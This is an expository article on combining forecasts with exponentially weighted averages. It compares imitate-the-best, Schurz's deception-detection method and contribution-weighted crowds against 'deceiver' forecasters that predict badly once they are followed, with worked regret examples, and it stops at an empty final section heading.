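# Weighted-average forecasting with exponential weights as a defence against deceptive forecasters

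## How forecasts are scored and what counts as deception

Weighted-average forecasting combines many predictions of the same event into one. The method that combines them, called the aggregator, averages the forecasts and gives more weight to forecasters with better records. With exponential weights, a forecaster's share of the average shrinks exponentially as its errors add up. The available forecasters, together called the pool, can be people, statistical models or rules of thumb. The aggregator requires only a prediction from each of them in every round and a record of how their earlier predictions turned out.

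The obvious way to choose a forecaster is by its past record, but a deceptive forecaster can build a good record before anyone relies on it and predict badly afterwards. The weighted average helps because its accumulated error provably never rises much above that of the best single forecaster in the pool, even if other forecasters behave this way.

The mathematics comes from online learning, a branch of machine learning where a program predicts one case at a time and receives the answer before predicting the next. Researchers there call the problem "prediction with expert advice". *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction* (Ortner, 2022) surveys the main algorithms, including a voting scheme that Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 and the exponentially weighted average that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set out in their 2006 textbook.

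The idea of deceptive forecasters comes from philosophy. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction, the practice of projecting past patterns into the future, without circular reasoning, because its past successes support its future success only for someone who already reasons inductively. In *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008), Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, proposed a way round this. He set out to show that meta-induction, which means predicting from the past success of prediction methods, does about as well as any available method in every possible world. Such a proof has to cover worlds that contain clairvoyants and worlds that contain forecasters who predict badly when they are trusted. Philosophers dispute whether the argument settles Hume's problem, though the results about forecasting don't depend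 on the answer. *Crossing Levels: Metainduction and the Problem of Induction* finds no convincing route from trust in methods back to ordinary induction about events.

### The prediction game

Schurz's framework is a game with m forecasters that runs for n rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1.
2. The aggregator sees these numbers and announces its own.
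3. The outcome, also a number between 0 and 1, becomes known.
4. Everyone receives a score.

In *Wise Crowds, Clever Meta-Inductivists*, Thorn specifies that the aggregator predicts after the forecasters, so it can copy or combine the predictions they have just announced.

Many questions fit this format. For "will it rain tomorrow?" the outcome is 1 or 0, and a forecast of 0.7 can mean a 70 per cent chance. A question with several possible answers can be split into yes-or-no questions; Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, treats sunny, rainy and windy weather as three separate events. A share price must be rescaled, which works only if its minimum and maximum are known. Ortner points out that in many practical settings nobody knows the range in advance. The forecasters must also be allowed to give values between 0 and 1 even when the outcome can only be 0 or 1, because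 otherwise the aggregator could not announce an average.

Outcomes can arise in any way under these rules. They may follow a pattern, they may be random, or an opponent may choose them after seeing the aggregator's prediction. Forecasters can also use any method to produce their numbers. Someone who claims to see the future can join the pool on the same terms as a meteorologist, and the aggregator weights both by their scores.

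### Loss and convexity

The score for one prediction is its loss, which ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for the worst possible one. If p is the prediction and e the outcome, the absolute loss is |p − e| and the squared loss is (p − e)². Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7 probability of rain and it rains, so e = 1. The absolute loss is 0.3 and the squared loss is 0.09.

The choice between absolute and squared loss affects what a forecaster has reason to say. If the chance of rain really is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected absolute loss of 0.42, while one who exaggerates and says 1 has an expected absolute loss of only 0.30. Under squared loss, the expected losses are 0.21 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the exaggerated one. To encourage honest probabilities, an aggregator should therefore use squared loss or another rule under which honest forecasts have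 the lowest expected loss. The guarantee for the weighted average holds under both absolute and squared loss.

What the guarantee does require is that the loss be convex: the loss of an average must never exceed the average of the losses. For two predictions p and q and any weight w between 0 and 1, writing ℓ for the loss,

ℓ(wp + (1 − w)q, e) ≤ w ℓ(p, e) + (1 − w) ℓ(q, e).

Suppose one forecaster announces 0.9, another announces 0.3, and the outcome is 1. Their squared losses are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The average of their forecasts is 0.6, which has a squared loss of 0.16. Under absolute loss, the forecasters' average loss and the loss of the average forecast are both 0.4. The average forecast has the smaller absolute loss when the outcome falls between the two forecasts. If the outcome is 0.5, for example, the forecasters' absolute losses are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3,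 and the average forecast's is 0.1.

Hit-or-miss scoring violates the condition. For example, a rule might assign a loss of 0 to any prediction within 0.1 of the outcome and a loss of 1 to any other. If the outcome is 1 and the forecasts are 0.95 and 0.3, their losses are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. But the average prediction, 0.625, has a loss of 1. Under such a rule, averaging a good forecast with a bad one can produce a prediction that scores as badly as the bad one.

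### Regret

Adding up a forecaster's losses over all rounds so far gives its cumulative loss. Write Lᵢ for the cumulative loss of forecaster i after n rounds and L for that of the aggregator. The aggregator's regret is the gap between its own total and the lowest total in the pool:

R = L − min(L₁, …, Lₘ).

Dividing this by n gives the regret per round. Instead of the losses used in machine learning, Schurz uses success scores, defined as 1 minus the loss, so the regret per round equals the best success rate in the pool minus the aggregator's.

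The table follows two forecasters and an aggregator that simply takes the midpoint of their predictions, with absolute losses in brackets.

| Round | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.75 (0.25) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.4) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.6 (0.4) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.8 (0.2) |
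| Cumulative loss | | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.25 |

Forecaster A has the lowest total, so the regret is 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45, or about 0.11 per round. If A and B carry on in the same way, an aggregator that keeps weighting them equally will add about 0.11 to its regret each round. To do better, it has to shift weight towards A as the evidence comes in.

An aggregator is no-regret if its regret per round is guaranteed to shrink to zero or below as the rounds accumulate, regardless of the outcomes and what the forecasters do. Total regret may grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If total regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, regret per round has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. Regret can also be negative. If the outcome is always 0.5 and two forecasters always predict 0.3 and 0.7, each loses 0.2 per round, while an aggregator that predicts their midpoint loses nothing.

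The aggregator is compared with the single forecaster who, in hindsight, did best over the whole game. Suppose one forecaster is perfect in odd rounds and another in even rounds, and each has a loss of 1 in the remaining rounds. Someone who switched between them at the right moments would lose nothing, but each forecaster's cumulative loss over n rounds is about n/2, and that is the standard the aggregator has to meet.

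A forecaster that joins late has no losses for the rounds it missed, and counting those rounds as perfect would rank it first on arrival. Schurz's lecture notes *Meta-Induction* (2020) instead assign it the aggregator's own record for those rounds.

### Why the benchmark is the best forecaster and not the truth

No method can guarantee that the aggregator's predictions will approach the truth. Suppose an opponent waits for the aggregator's prediction, then picks the outcome 1 if the prediction is 0.5 or lower and the outcome 0 if it is higher. The aggregator's absolute loss is then at least 0.5 in every round, however it makes its predictions. Feldbacher-Escamilla calls such an opponent a daemon and uses it to model the philosophical sceptic's worst case.

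Ortner describes two ways around this problem. One is to assume something about how the outcomes arise, for example that they follow a fixed but unknown probability distribution. The other is to leave the outcomes unrestricted and require only that the aggregator do about as well as the best forecaster in a given pool. The second is the safer defence against deception because it does not depend on assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

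It is also achievable, in large part because the loss is convex. The aggregator's loss in any round is at most the weighted average of the forecasters' losses. So when the daemon inflicts a loss of 0.5 on the aggregator, the forecasters' weighted average loss is at least 0.5, and the benchmark tends to get worse too. This alone does not bound the regret, because the losses could fall on different forecasters in different rounds and largely spare the best one. The exponential weights are needed to handle that case.

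A relative guarantee is only as good as the pool of forecasters. Feldbacher-Escamilla notes that a method can be optimal in this sense and still do worse than a coin flip if every available forecaster does. For yes-or-no outcomes, a simple partial remedy is to add a dummy forecaster that always says 0.5. Its absolute loss is 0.5 in every round, so the best record in the pool can never be worse than that, and a no-regret aggregator's average loss cannot stay above 0.5 in the long run. Getting well below 0.5 still requires at least one informed forecaster.

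### What makes a forecaster a deceiver

Schurz describes deceivers as players "whose success goes down as soon as they are favored", meaning forecasters whose predictions get worse when the aggregator relies on them. The computer simulations in his notes, which Paul Thorn programmed, use the most extreme version, in which the deceiver predicts incorrectly whenever the aggregator has chosen it as favourite and correctly in every other round. The definition also covers milder cases, such as a forecaster whose average loss is 0.1 when ignored and 0.4 when followed. When the aggregator spreads its reliance over the whole pool, a forecaster counts as a deceiver if its predictions worsen as its weight rises.

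The aggregator chooses based on earlier rounds, so anyone who knows its rule and can see the past losses can work out the choice in advance. A deceiver with this information can therefore know whether it is the favourite before it forecasts, even though forecasters move before the aggregator.

The definition does not depend on intent. Schurz's own example is a stock market bubble, in which people buy shares because the price has risen, and their buying pushes the price to a level from which it falls. A forecast of further gains can then fail just as people act on it, even if nobody planned it. A lobbyist who shades every forecast in the same direction does intend to mislead, but he is not a deceiver under this definition because his predictions are equally bad whether or not anyone listens. Leaving intent out suits the aggregator, which has access to predictions and losses but not to motives.

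The lobbyist is a bad forecaster rather than a deceptive one. Someone who loses 0.6 in every round has a cumulative loss of 6 after ten rounds, and that record is a fair guide to the eleventh. An extreme deceiver that nobody has yet relied on has a cumulative loss of 0 after ten rounds, but will lose 1 in the eleventh if the aggregator picks it. Its record is accurate, but covers only rounds in which it was not the favourite. Deceivers must also be able to predict well, or the aggregator would never rely on them.

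A good forecaster whose accuracy declines for unrelated reasons, such as a polling model that stops working when voters change their habits, is harder to tell apart from a deceiver. If the decline follows a rise in the forecaster's weight, a single episode looks the same in both cases. Only repeated episodes reveal the difference, because a deceiver becomes accurate again when the aggregator stops relying on it and the outdated model does not.

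These distinctions don't affect the regret guarantee. Ortner observes that the analysis depends only on the sequence of losses each forecaster produces, not on the outcomes themselves. A forecast deliberately spoiled by a deceiver and one defeated by an adversarially chosen outcome both produce a high loss in that round. Theorems that hold for every possible sequence of losses therefore cover deceivers without a separate assumption about them.

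Someone who has to rely on a pool of forecasters that may include deceivers can respond in three ways. They can copy, in each round, the forecaster with the lowest cumulative loss so far, which Schurz calls imitate-the-best. They can identify the deceivers and exclude them. Or they can keep everyone and predict the weighted average of the forecasts, with each forecaster's weight proportional to exp(−η × cumulative loss). The learning rate η sets how strongly differences in cumulative loss affect the weights.

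## Following the forecaster with the best record

Imitate-the-best copies the forecaster with the lowest cumulative loss so far, called the favourite. Thorn and Schurz (2012) specify in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that the method changes its favourite as soon as another forecaster has a strictly better record, and that a fixed ordering of the forecasters breaks ties.

### When copying the leader works

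The method is easy to run because it has no learning rate to set and no average to compute. It also works where yes and no are the only permitted answers, because it only repeats forecasts that somebody in the pool has made. It does not need a convex loss. Thorn and Schurz note that its main theorem holds for every monotonic loss function. A loss function is monotonic if a prediction further from the outcome never scores better than a closer one.

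The computer scientist David Wolpert presents a game strategy, devised by Parrondo, that uses the same idea. In simplified form, it copies whichever method has the highest accumulated payoff. *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, a reply to Wolpert, classes the strategy as a version of imitate-the-best.

*The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* gives a theorem about imitate-the-best. Suppose that from round b onward one forecaster has a strictly lower cumulative loss than all the others. Then after n rounds the success rate of imitate-the-best is at most b/n below that of the best forecaster in the pool.

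Once the leader has settled, the method copies its forecasts and incurs the same loss in every later round, so all the regret comes from the first b rounds. Each round's loss is at most 1, so those rounds add at most b to the regret. Regret per round over n rounds is therefore at most b/n, regardless of the number of forecasters. For example, if the leader settles by round 20, regret per round is at most 0.02 after 1,000 rounds.

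This bound is usually loose, because most of the early rounds add no regret either. The favourite starts each round with the lowest total in the pool. If nobody has a lower total when the round ends, the method's loss equals the rise in the benchmark, so regret stays the same. If someone has overtaken the favourite, regret grows by the gap between them, which is at most 1. Total regret is therefore at most the number of times the lead changes. If the lead changes three times in the first 20 rounds and never again, regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 3, or 0.003 per round.

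In his lecture notes, Schurz calls this the delay problem. The method loses up to one unit of score before it responds to a change of leader, and it never recovers that loss because regret under imitate-the-best cannot fall. The method therefore never beats the best forecaster in the pool, though an average of forecasts sometimes does.

The four-round table in the previous section shows how small the regret of imitate-the-best can be. If it had started with forecaster A, who led from round 1, it would have matched A exactly. If it had started with B, it would have lost 0.4 in round 1, switched to A, and finished with a total loss of 1.1, against A's 0.8. Its regret would then stay at 0.3 for as long as A kept the lead, whereas the midpoint's regret would keep growing.

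One of Schurz's computer simulations in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) covers a longer game of this kind. One forecaster takes the lead for good after round 170, and the success rate of imitate-the-best converges on that forecaster's. With b = 170, the theorem limits the gap to 0.17 at round 1,000 and 0.01 at round 17,000.

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, observes that if one forecaster stays ahead, the weighted average soon gives it all the weight and copies that forecaster, as imitate-the-best does. According to his lecture notes, this takes slightly longer than switching to the leader outright. Imitate-the-best would therefore be the natural choice if a user could be sure that the pool had a lasting leader.

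The user can't tell from the record after n rounds whether round b has passed. A forecaster who has led for 500 rounds may lose the lead in the next one. Thorn calls the assumption of a lasting leader "rather strong". It fails whenever two or more of the leading forecasters keep overtaking each other, which deceivers can bring about.

### Two deceivers

Suppose the pool consists of two extreme deceivers, A and B, each of which is wrong exactly when it is the favourite. If they are tied, A is the favourite. The table shows the first six rounds of a yes-or-no game, with losses in brackets.

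| Round | Totals before the round (A, B) | Favourite | Outcome | A | B | Imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 1 | 0 (1) | 1 (0) | 0 (1) |
| 2 | 1, 0 | B | 0 | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 3 | 1, 1 | A | 0 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| 4 | 2, 1 | B | 1 | 1 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| 5 | 2, 2 | A | 1 | 0 (1) | 1 (0) | 0 (1) |
| 6 | 3, 2 | B | 0 | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Cumulative loss | | | | 3 | 3 | 6 |

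In round 1 the totals are level, so the method copies A, and A errs. That puts B ahead, so the method copies B in round 2, and B errs. The totals are level again, and the cycle repeats. After 1,000 rounds the method has a cumulative loss of 1,000, while A and B have 500 each. Its regret is 500, and regret per round stays at 0.5 however long the game goes on.

A different tie rule doesn't help. If the method keeps copying the same forecaster until the other is strictly ahead, it copies A once, then B twice, then A twice, and so on, and still errs in every round.

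Nobody could have gained by sticking with A or B, since each is right only half the time. The method's harm is clearer if the pool also contains an honest forecaster, C, who loses 0.3 in every round whether or not anyone is listening. The next table gives the cumulative losses after each round.

| Round | Favourite | A | B | C | Imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
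| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 7 | C | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 8 | A | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 9 | B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 7.2 |

After ten rounds all three forecasters have a total of 3, and the pattern repeats. Over 1,000 rounds the method loses 720, whereas following C throughout would have lost 300. The method does switch to C, but C's total rises by 0.3 in every round, while the deceivers predict perfectly as long as the method doesn't follow them. The deceivers soon have better records than C again, and the method switches back to them.

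Milder deceivers do less damage. If A and B are the only forecasters, and each loses 0.4 when the method follows it and 0.1 when it doesn't, the method loses 0.4 per round while A and B each lose an average of 0.25. The regret of 0.15 per round still adds up to 150 over 1,000 rounds.

A and B must know every outcome in advance to err this reliably, so Thorn and Schurz describe such "systematic deceivers" as clairvoyant. No real forecaster is clairvoyant, but the same losses can arise without foresight. Suppose A predicts rain every day, B predicts no rain every day, and the weather alternates between dry and wet, starting with a dry day. If ties go to A, the method copies A on every dry day and B on every wet day, so it is always wrong.

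In Schurz's stock market bubble, the favourite again fails without any foresight being involved. The investors choose what to buy rather than announce numbers, but Thorn and Schurz point out that the results also apply to games in which players choose actions and receive payoffs. An investor who puts everything into the share with the best record is in effect using imitate-the-best. Schurz compares the weighted average to a portfolio that spreads the money over several shares.

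The comparison with a bubble is loose. In the game, a single aggregator's choice is enough to make the favourite fail, but a bubble requires many people to make the same choice, so one small investor who copies the leader does not cause the crash. The deceivers in the game also fail immediately, while a bubble can keep growing for months after people start to buy, and early followers may profit.

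### Waiting for a clear lead

In the alternating-weather example, the method fails because it reacts to tiny changes in the ranking. Schurz's cautious variant, εITB, switches to a new favourite only if that forecaster's success rate exceeds the current favourite's by more than a small margin, ε.

With ε = 0.05 and the same alternating weather, the cautious method copies A on the first day and is wrong. B then has a success rate of 1 against A's 0, so the method switches to B. A sometimes ties B after that but never gets ahead, so the method never switches back. Like B, it is wrong on wet days and right on dry ones, and its regret stays at 1. The original method's regret in this game is 500 after 1,000 days.

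Caution therefore deals with forecasters whose records cross by accident, as long as the differences between them stay small. In other games, it can increase the loss. If the favourite succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a rival 84 per cent, a margin of 0.05 can keep the method with the favourite permanently, which adds 40 units of loss in every 1,000 rounds.

Deceivers can defeat the cautious method without knowing the margin. Each only has to keep erring while it is the favourite. Suppose the method switches from A to B at round 1,000, when B's success rate is 0.05 higher, a lead of 50 correct predictions. If B then errs in every round and A is right in every round, B's lead disappears by round 1,050. A needs about 55 more correct predictions to lead by 0.05 in success rate. The method is wrong in every round from the switch to B until it returns to A at around round 1,105.

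The next spell with A follows the same pattern but lasts somewhat longer, because a given margin in success rate takes more rounds to build up as the game goes on. The larger ε is, the longer the spells last. In his lecture notes, Schurz describes the result as success rates that oscillate in step with the method's switching threshold. Since in every round one of the two deceivers is right, the better of them always has a success rate of at least one half, and the cautious method's regret per round is no lower than the original's.

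Schurz simulated this game with four deceivers and ε = 0.05. The cautious method guesses the first event correctly, without any record to go on. After that it copies the favourite, who is wrong every time, so its success rate falls towards zero. The four deceivers have an average success rate of 3/4, because only the favourite is wrong in each round. These figures follow from the rule set for the deceivers, so they illustrate how the method fails but don't show how common such forecasters are.

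### Why no rule for choosing a favourite is safe

A method could also choose whom to copy by looking only at the last 50 rounds, giving recent losses extra weight, or keeping each favourite for at least 100 rounds. These are all one-favourite methods, meaning that they copy a single forecaster in each round. Schurz's lecture notes state a theorem that every one-favourite method fails to match the best forecaster in at least one possible game.

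The reason is a counting argument. If a fixed rule picks a favourite from past predictions and outcomes, its next pick is predictable. So for any such rule and any pool of m forecasters, where m is at least 2, there is a possible game in which in every round the forecaster it picks loses 1 and all the others lose 0.

After n rounds of this game the method has lost n. The forecasters' totals also add up to n, because exactly one of them lost 1 in each round. The lowest of m totals cannot be higher than their average, n/m, so the regret satisfies

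R ≥ n − n/m = n(1 − 1/m).

Regret per round is at least 0.5 with two forecasters, 0.75 with four, as in Schurz's simulation, and 0.9 with ten. The method does worse against a larger pool of deceivers because each is the favourite less often and so has a better record. Thorn and Schurz describe the same pattern, in which the success rate of a one-favourite method goes to zero against systematic deceivers while the deceivers' own success rates stay at one half or more.

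Following the forecaster with the best record can fail even when no forecaster can foresee the outcomes. Suppose one forecaster always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and an opponent chooses each outcome to make the rule's current pick wrong. The rule then loses 1 in every round, while one of the two forecasters is wrong in at most half of them.

The argument depends on the method's choice of forecaster being predictable. A method that chooses at random can avoid the problem if neither the forecasters nor whoever determines the outcomes can see the choice before they act. Averaging avoids it by relying on a single forecaster only when that forecaster's past record has earned it nearly all the weight.

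How much the theorem matters depends on what the method is for. Schurz wants to justify induction in every possible world, so he must rule out any method that fails in even one kind of game, however rare. Someone choosing between weather services has less to worry about, since there is no obvious way that one more person relying on a service would make its forecasts worse. The danger is greater where forecasters gain from being followed and can tell when they are, or where many people act on the same forecast.

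Schurz (2023) adds that the weighted average dominates all one-favourite methods, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as any one-favourite method in its own pool, and in some games it does better. The theorem still applies to a method that excludes suspected deceivers and then copies one of the remaining forecasters, because that is still a one-favourite method.

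## Detecting deceivers and excluding them

Imitate-the-best fails against deceivers because it keeps returning to them. An aggregator that could recognise deceivers would exclude them permanently, so their forecasts could no longer affect its prediction. A weighted average gives a deceiver some influence until its losses have reduced its weight.

Suppose ten forecasters have equal records, so each has a tenth of the weight. Nine of them give a 0.8 probability of rain, the tenth is a deceiver who says 0, and it rains. The average is 0.72, which has a squared loss of about 0.08. Without the deceiver, the average would have been 0.8 and the loss 0.04.

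Schurz points out that weighting forecasters in proportion to their success rates never gets rid of a bad one. If two forecasters have steady success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the weaker one keeps 40 per cent of the weight forever, and the aggregator's success rate need not approach the better forecaster's.

An aggregator may also have evidence that isn't in the record. If it learns that an analyst is secretly selling the shares he recommends, it can exclude him before his first bad forecast, whereas a method that uses only losses can't respond until some have occurred.

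### The avoidance method

Usually no such evidence exists, and the aggregator has to find deceivers from the record alone. Schurz (2019), in *Hume's problem solved*, calls this approach "deception detection and avoidance meta-induction", or ITBN. The aggregator compares each forecaster's success as the favourite with that forecaster's overall success, labels it a deceiver if the gap is too large, and follows the best of the rest.

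A simple rule of this kind has a threshold d and takes these steps after every round:

1. For each forecaster that has ever been the favourite, compute its average loss in those rounds.
2. Subtract its average loss over all rounds.
3. If the difference is greater than d, label the forecaster a deceiver.
4. In the next round, copy the unlabelled forecaster with the lowest cumulative loss.

The rule works well in the earlier game with two extreme deceivers, A and B, and an honest forecaster, C, who loses 0.3 in every round. With d = 0.2, the aggregator copies A in round 1 and B in round 2, and loses 1 each time. Both deceivers then have an average loss of 1 as the favourite and 0.5 overall, so the rule labels them both. From round 3 onward the aggregator copies C. Its total loss after 1,000 rounds is 301.4, compared with 720 for imitate-the-best.

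The aggregator's regret is still about 300. A and B predict perfectly once the aggregator ignores them, so each finishes with a cumulative loss of 1. The aggregator could not have matched that loss by copying either of them, because they would have started making mistakes again. Regret therefore overstates the harm from exclusion in this game.

As a one-favourite method, ITBN cannot always match the best forecaster in the pool. Any guarantee for it must use a weaker benchmark, the best forecaster without a label. Even this guarantee requires a lasting leader or, as Thorn and Schurz add, a finite set of nearly equal best forecasters.

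For the simple rule above, the threshold itself gives a bound. Suppose that after n rounds none of the forecasters the aggregator has followed carries a label. Let kᵢ be the number of rounds in which forecaster i was the favourite and aᵢ its average loss in those rounds. Since i has no label, aᵢ is at most Lᵢ/n + d. The aggregator copied its favourites, so its average loss is

L/n = Σ (kᵢ/n) aᵢ ≤ Σ (kᵢ/n)(Lᵢ/n) + d.

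If every forecaster the rule followed finishes with an average loss within s of the best unlabelled forecaster's, the rule's regret per round against that best forecaster is at most s + d, plus any losses from following forecasters before they were labelled. Since d doesn't shrink as the game goes on, the rule is not no-regret even against this weaker benchmark.

### How labels go wrong

A deceiver can stay below the threshold. If it is the favourite in a share f of the rounds, with an average loss of a in those rounds and b in the others, the gap the rule measures is

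a − (fa + (1 − f)b) = (1 − f)(a − b).

The milder deceivers in the previous section lose 0.4 when the aggregator follows them and 0.1 when it doesn't, and each is the favourite half the time. The gap is 0.15, so a threshold of 0.2 misses both, and the aggregator's regret stays at 0.15 per round, as with imitate-the-best.

By the same formula, the gap shrinks the longer a deceiver remains the favourite. In a weak pool, where the same deceiver might lead for 90 per cent of the rounds, the gap is only 0.03, because the deceiver's bad rounds make up most of its overall record. Comparing a with b directly would avoid this, but the aggregator would have few rounds from which to estimate b.

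A threshold of 0.1 would catch the milder deceivers but also some honest forecasters. For example, an honest forecaster who answers yes-or-no questions might have a 20 per cent chance of error in each round, independently of the others. In its first ten rounds, nobody follows it and it makes two errors. In the next ten, it is the favourite. The aggregator labels it a deceiver if it makes five or more errors as the favourite, which has a probability of 3.3 per cent. If the aggregator tests 20 such forecasters, its chance of wrongly labelling at least one is 49 per cent.

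The forecaster that becomes the favourite is also likely to have been lucky. If the same forecaster makes no errors in its first ten rounds, three errors in the next ten are enough to label it a deceiver, and this has a 32 per cent chance of happening. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a return from good luck to average luck resembles deception. In a pool of 20 such forecasters, the chance that at least one has a perfect record after ten rounds is about 90 per cent.

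Longer records reduce these errors. If an honest forecaster's long-run average loss is known, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that its average over k independent rounds exceeds that figure by more than d to exp(−2kd²). To keep the chance of any false label among m honest forecasters below δ, it is therefore enough to wait until each has been the favourite for

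k = ln(m/δ) / (2d²)

rounds. With 20 forecasters and δ = 0.05, that means 75 rounds for a threshold of 0.2 and 300 rounds for a threshold of 0.1.

The aggregator can catch an extreme deceiver sooner by starting with a high threshold and lowering it as the record grows. Under the same formula, a forecaster with a gap of 0.5 gets a label after being the favourite in about 12 rounds. Small gaps take much longer to establish, and the aggregator bears the deceiver's losses in the meantime.

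A false label is also hard to reverse. Suppose the honest forecaster is labelled a deceiver after making five errors in ten rounds as the favourite. The aggregator stops following it, so its average loss as the favourite stays at 0.5 while its overall average loss falls towards 0.2. The gap between the two averages grows from 0.15 to about 0.3, which makes the forecaster look more deceptive as it continues to predict honestly. The aggregator could give it another trial as the favourite, but a real deceiver would get the same trial by predicting well while nobody followed it.

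Finally, the rule may label every forecaster a deceiver. If the two milder deceivers are the whole pool, a threshold of 0.1 excludes both after two rounds. The aggregator could then always predict 0.5, but on yes-or-no questions it would lose 0.5 per round, more than the 0.4 it lost by copying the deceivers. If it cancels the labels instead, it returns to imitate-the-best.

### Exclusion in forecasting practice

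Researchers studying human forecasters have mostly tried to exclude inaccurate forecasters, whether or not they are dishonest. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measure each judge's performance relative to the group. Their contribution-weighted model keeps only judges with positive contributions and takes a weighted average of those judges' forecasts.

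One way to measure a judge's contribution is to compare the crowd's loss with and without that judge. Suppose three judges announce 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the outcome is 1. Their average is 0.6, with a squared loss of 0.16. Without the judge who said 0.2, the average would be 0.8 and the loss 0.04, so that judge raised the crowd's loss by 0.12. Without the judge who said 0.9, the loss would rise to 0.30. A judge who always announces the average of the others contributes nothing by this measure, however accurate that average is.

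Budescu and Chen tested the model on 1,233 judges who forecast almost 200 current events. It did better than unweighted models and models that weight judges by their absolute performance. They replicated the result with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank, and attribute the model's advantage to its ability to find experts who consistently outperform the crowd. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later reported results for the model from a multiyear geopolitical forecasting tournament, but this is not an independent test because the two papers share authors.

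These results support selecting forecasters by their records, but are weaker evidence that doing so works against deceivers. A deceiver who predicts well until people rely on it would have a positive contribution, so the model would give it more weight. *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen's working-paper version of the article, proposes removing poor performers "if we can identify them", but such a deceiver is not yet a poor performer when the aggregator has to decide.

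Chen's slides for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme with funding from a US intelligence research agency, list "dishonest forecasters" among the things the model is robust to. The summary slide doesn't define dishonesty or quantify the claim. A forecaster who always gives false answers soon has a negative contribution, so robustness to such people would not imply robustness to someone who waits until they have influence before deceiving.

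Selection can also make a crowd much smaller. In 50 simulation runs reported in the slides, a crowd of 15 contributors, chosen with 40 practice questions, achieved a score of 93.97 and a saving of 46 per cent. However, practice questions take time to score. Forty daily weather forecasts take less than six weeks, while forty questions about annual economic growth in one country would take forty years.

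A smaller crowd gives up some of the benefit of averaging, which comes from errors that cancel out. Thorn and Schurz recount Francis Galton's report of a 1906 contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. They also cite a formula from Krogh and Vedelsby that makes the effect exact for an unweighted average under squared loss:

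crowd's loss = average individual loss − average squared distance of the forecasts from the crowd's average.

Excluding an inaccurate forecaster reduces the average individual loss, but it can make the average forecast worse by reducing the spread of the forecasts even more. Suppose three people predict a rescaled share price as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the outcome is 0.5. Their average is correct. The person who said 0.2 has the worst individual loss, but without their forecast the average would be 0.65, with a squared loss of 0.0225. Ranking forecasters by their contribution to the average, instead of by their individual records, would avoid excluding this person.

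A trimmed average excludes individual forecasts, not forecasters, by dropping a fixed number of the highest and lowest predictions in each round and averaging the rest. If five forecasters say 0.1, 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85, the ordinary average is 0.64. Dropping one forecast from each end gives 0.75, which is better if the outcome is 1 but worse if it is 0, because trimming then removes the most accurate forecast. Trimming needs no past record, so it works from the first round, and a single deceiver cannot gain more influence by building a good record. But the deceiver can still pull the average by staying just inside the range of the other forecasts, and if several deceivers all say 0.1, trimming one forecast from each end leaves the others in the average.

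### Exclusion by record, without labels

Schurz's simplest weighted method excludes every forecaster whose success rate is no higher than the aggregator's own. It weights the others in proportion to how far their success rates exceed the aggregator's. Suppose the aggregator's average loss is 0.35 and three forecasters have average losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The first two are ahead by 0.15 and 0.05, so they receive 75 and 25 per cent of the weight, and the third receives none.

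For convex losses, Thorn and Schurz show that this method's regret per round is at most √(m/n) for m forecasters and n rounds, even against systematic deceivers. With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.1. If the method excludes everyone, it guesses at random, but this does much less harm than when the avoidance method labels everyone. The method excludes everyone only when no forecaster has a better record than the aggregator, so its regret is zero or negative at that point.

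Exponential weights reduce a poor forecaster's influence gradually instead of cutting it off. In simulations by Schurz and Thorn, they were better than the simple method at avoiding large regrets over all possible sequences. The simple method did better on regular sequences because it dropped weak forecasters faster.

The table compares the information each method needs. Only the avoidance method labels anyone a deceiver.

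| Method | Information it uses | When an excluded forecaster can return |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance method | Losses, and who was the favourite in each round | After a new trial as the favourite |
| Contribution-weighted model | Past performance relative to the crowd | When its contribution becomes positive |
| Small selected crowd | Results on practice questions | At the next selection |
| Trimmed average | Current forecasts only | In the next round |
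| Schurz's simplest weighted method | Losses of the forecasters and the aggregator | When its record is better than the aggregator's |

### When exclusion is worth the risk

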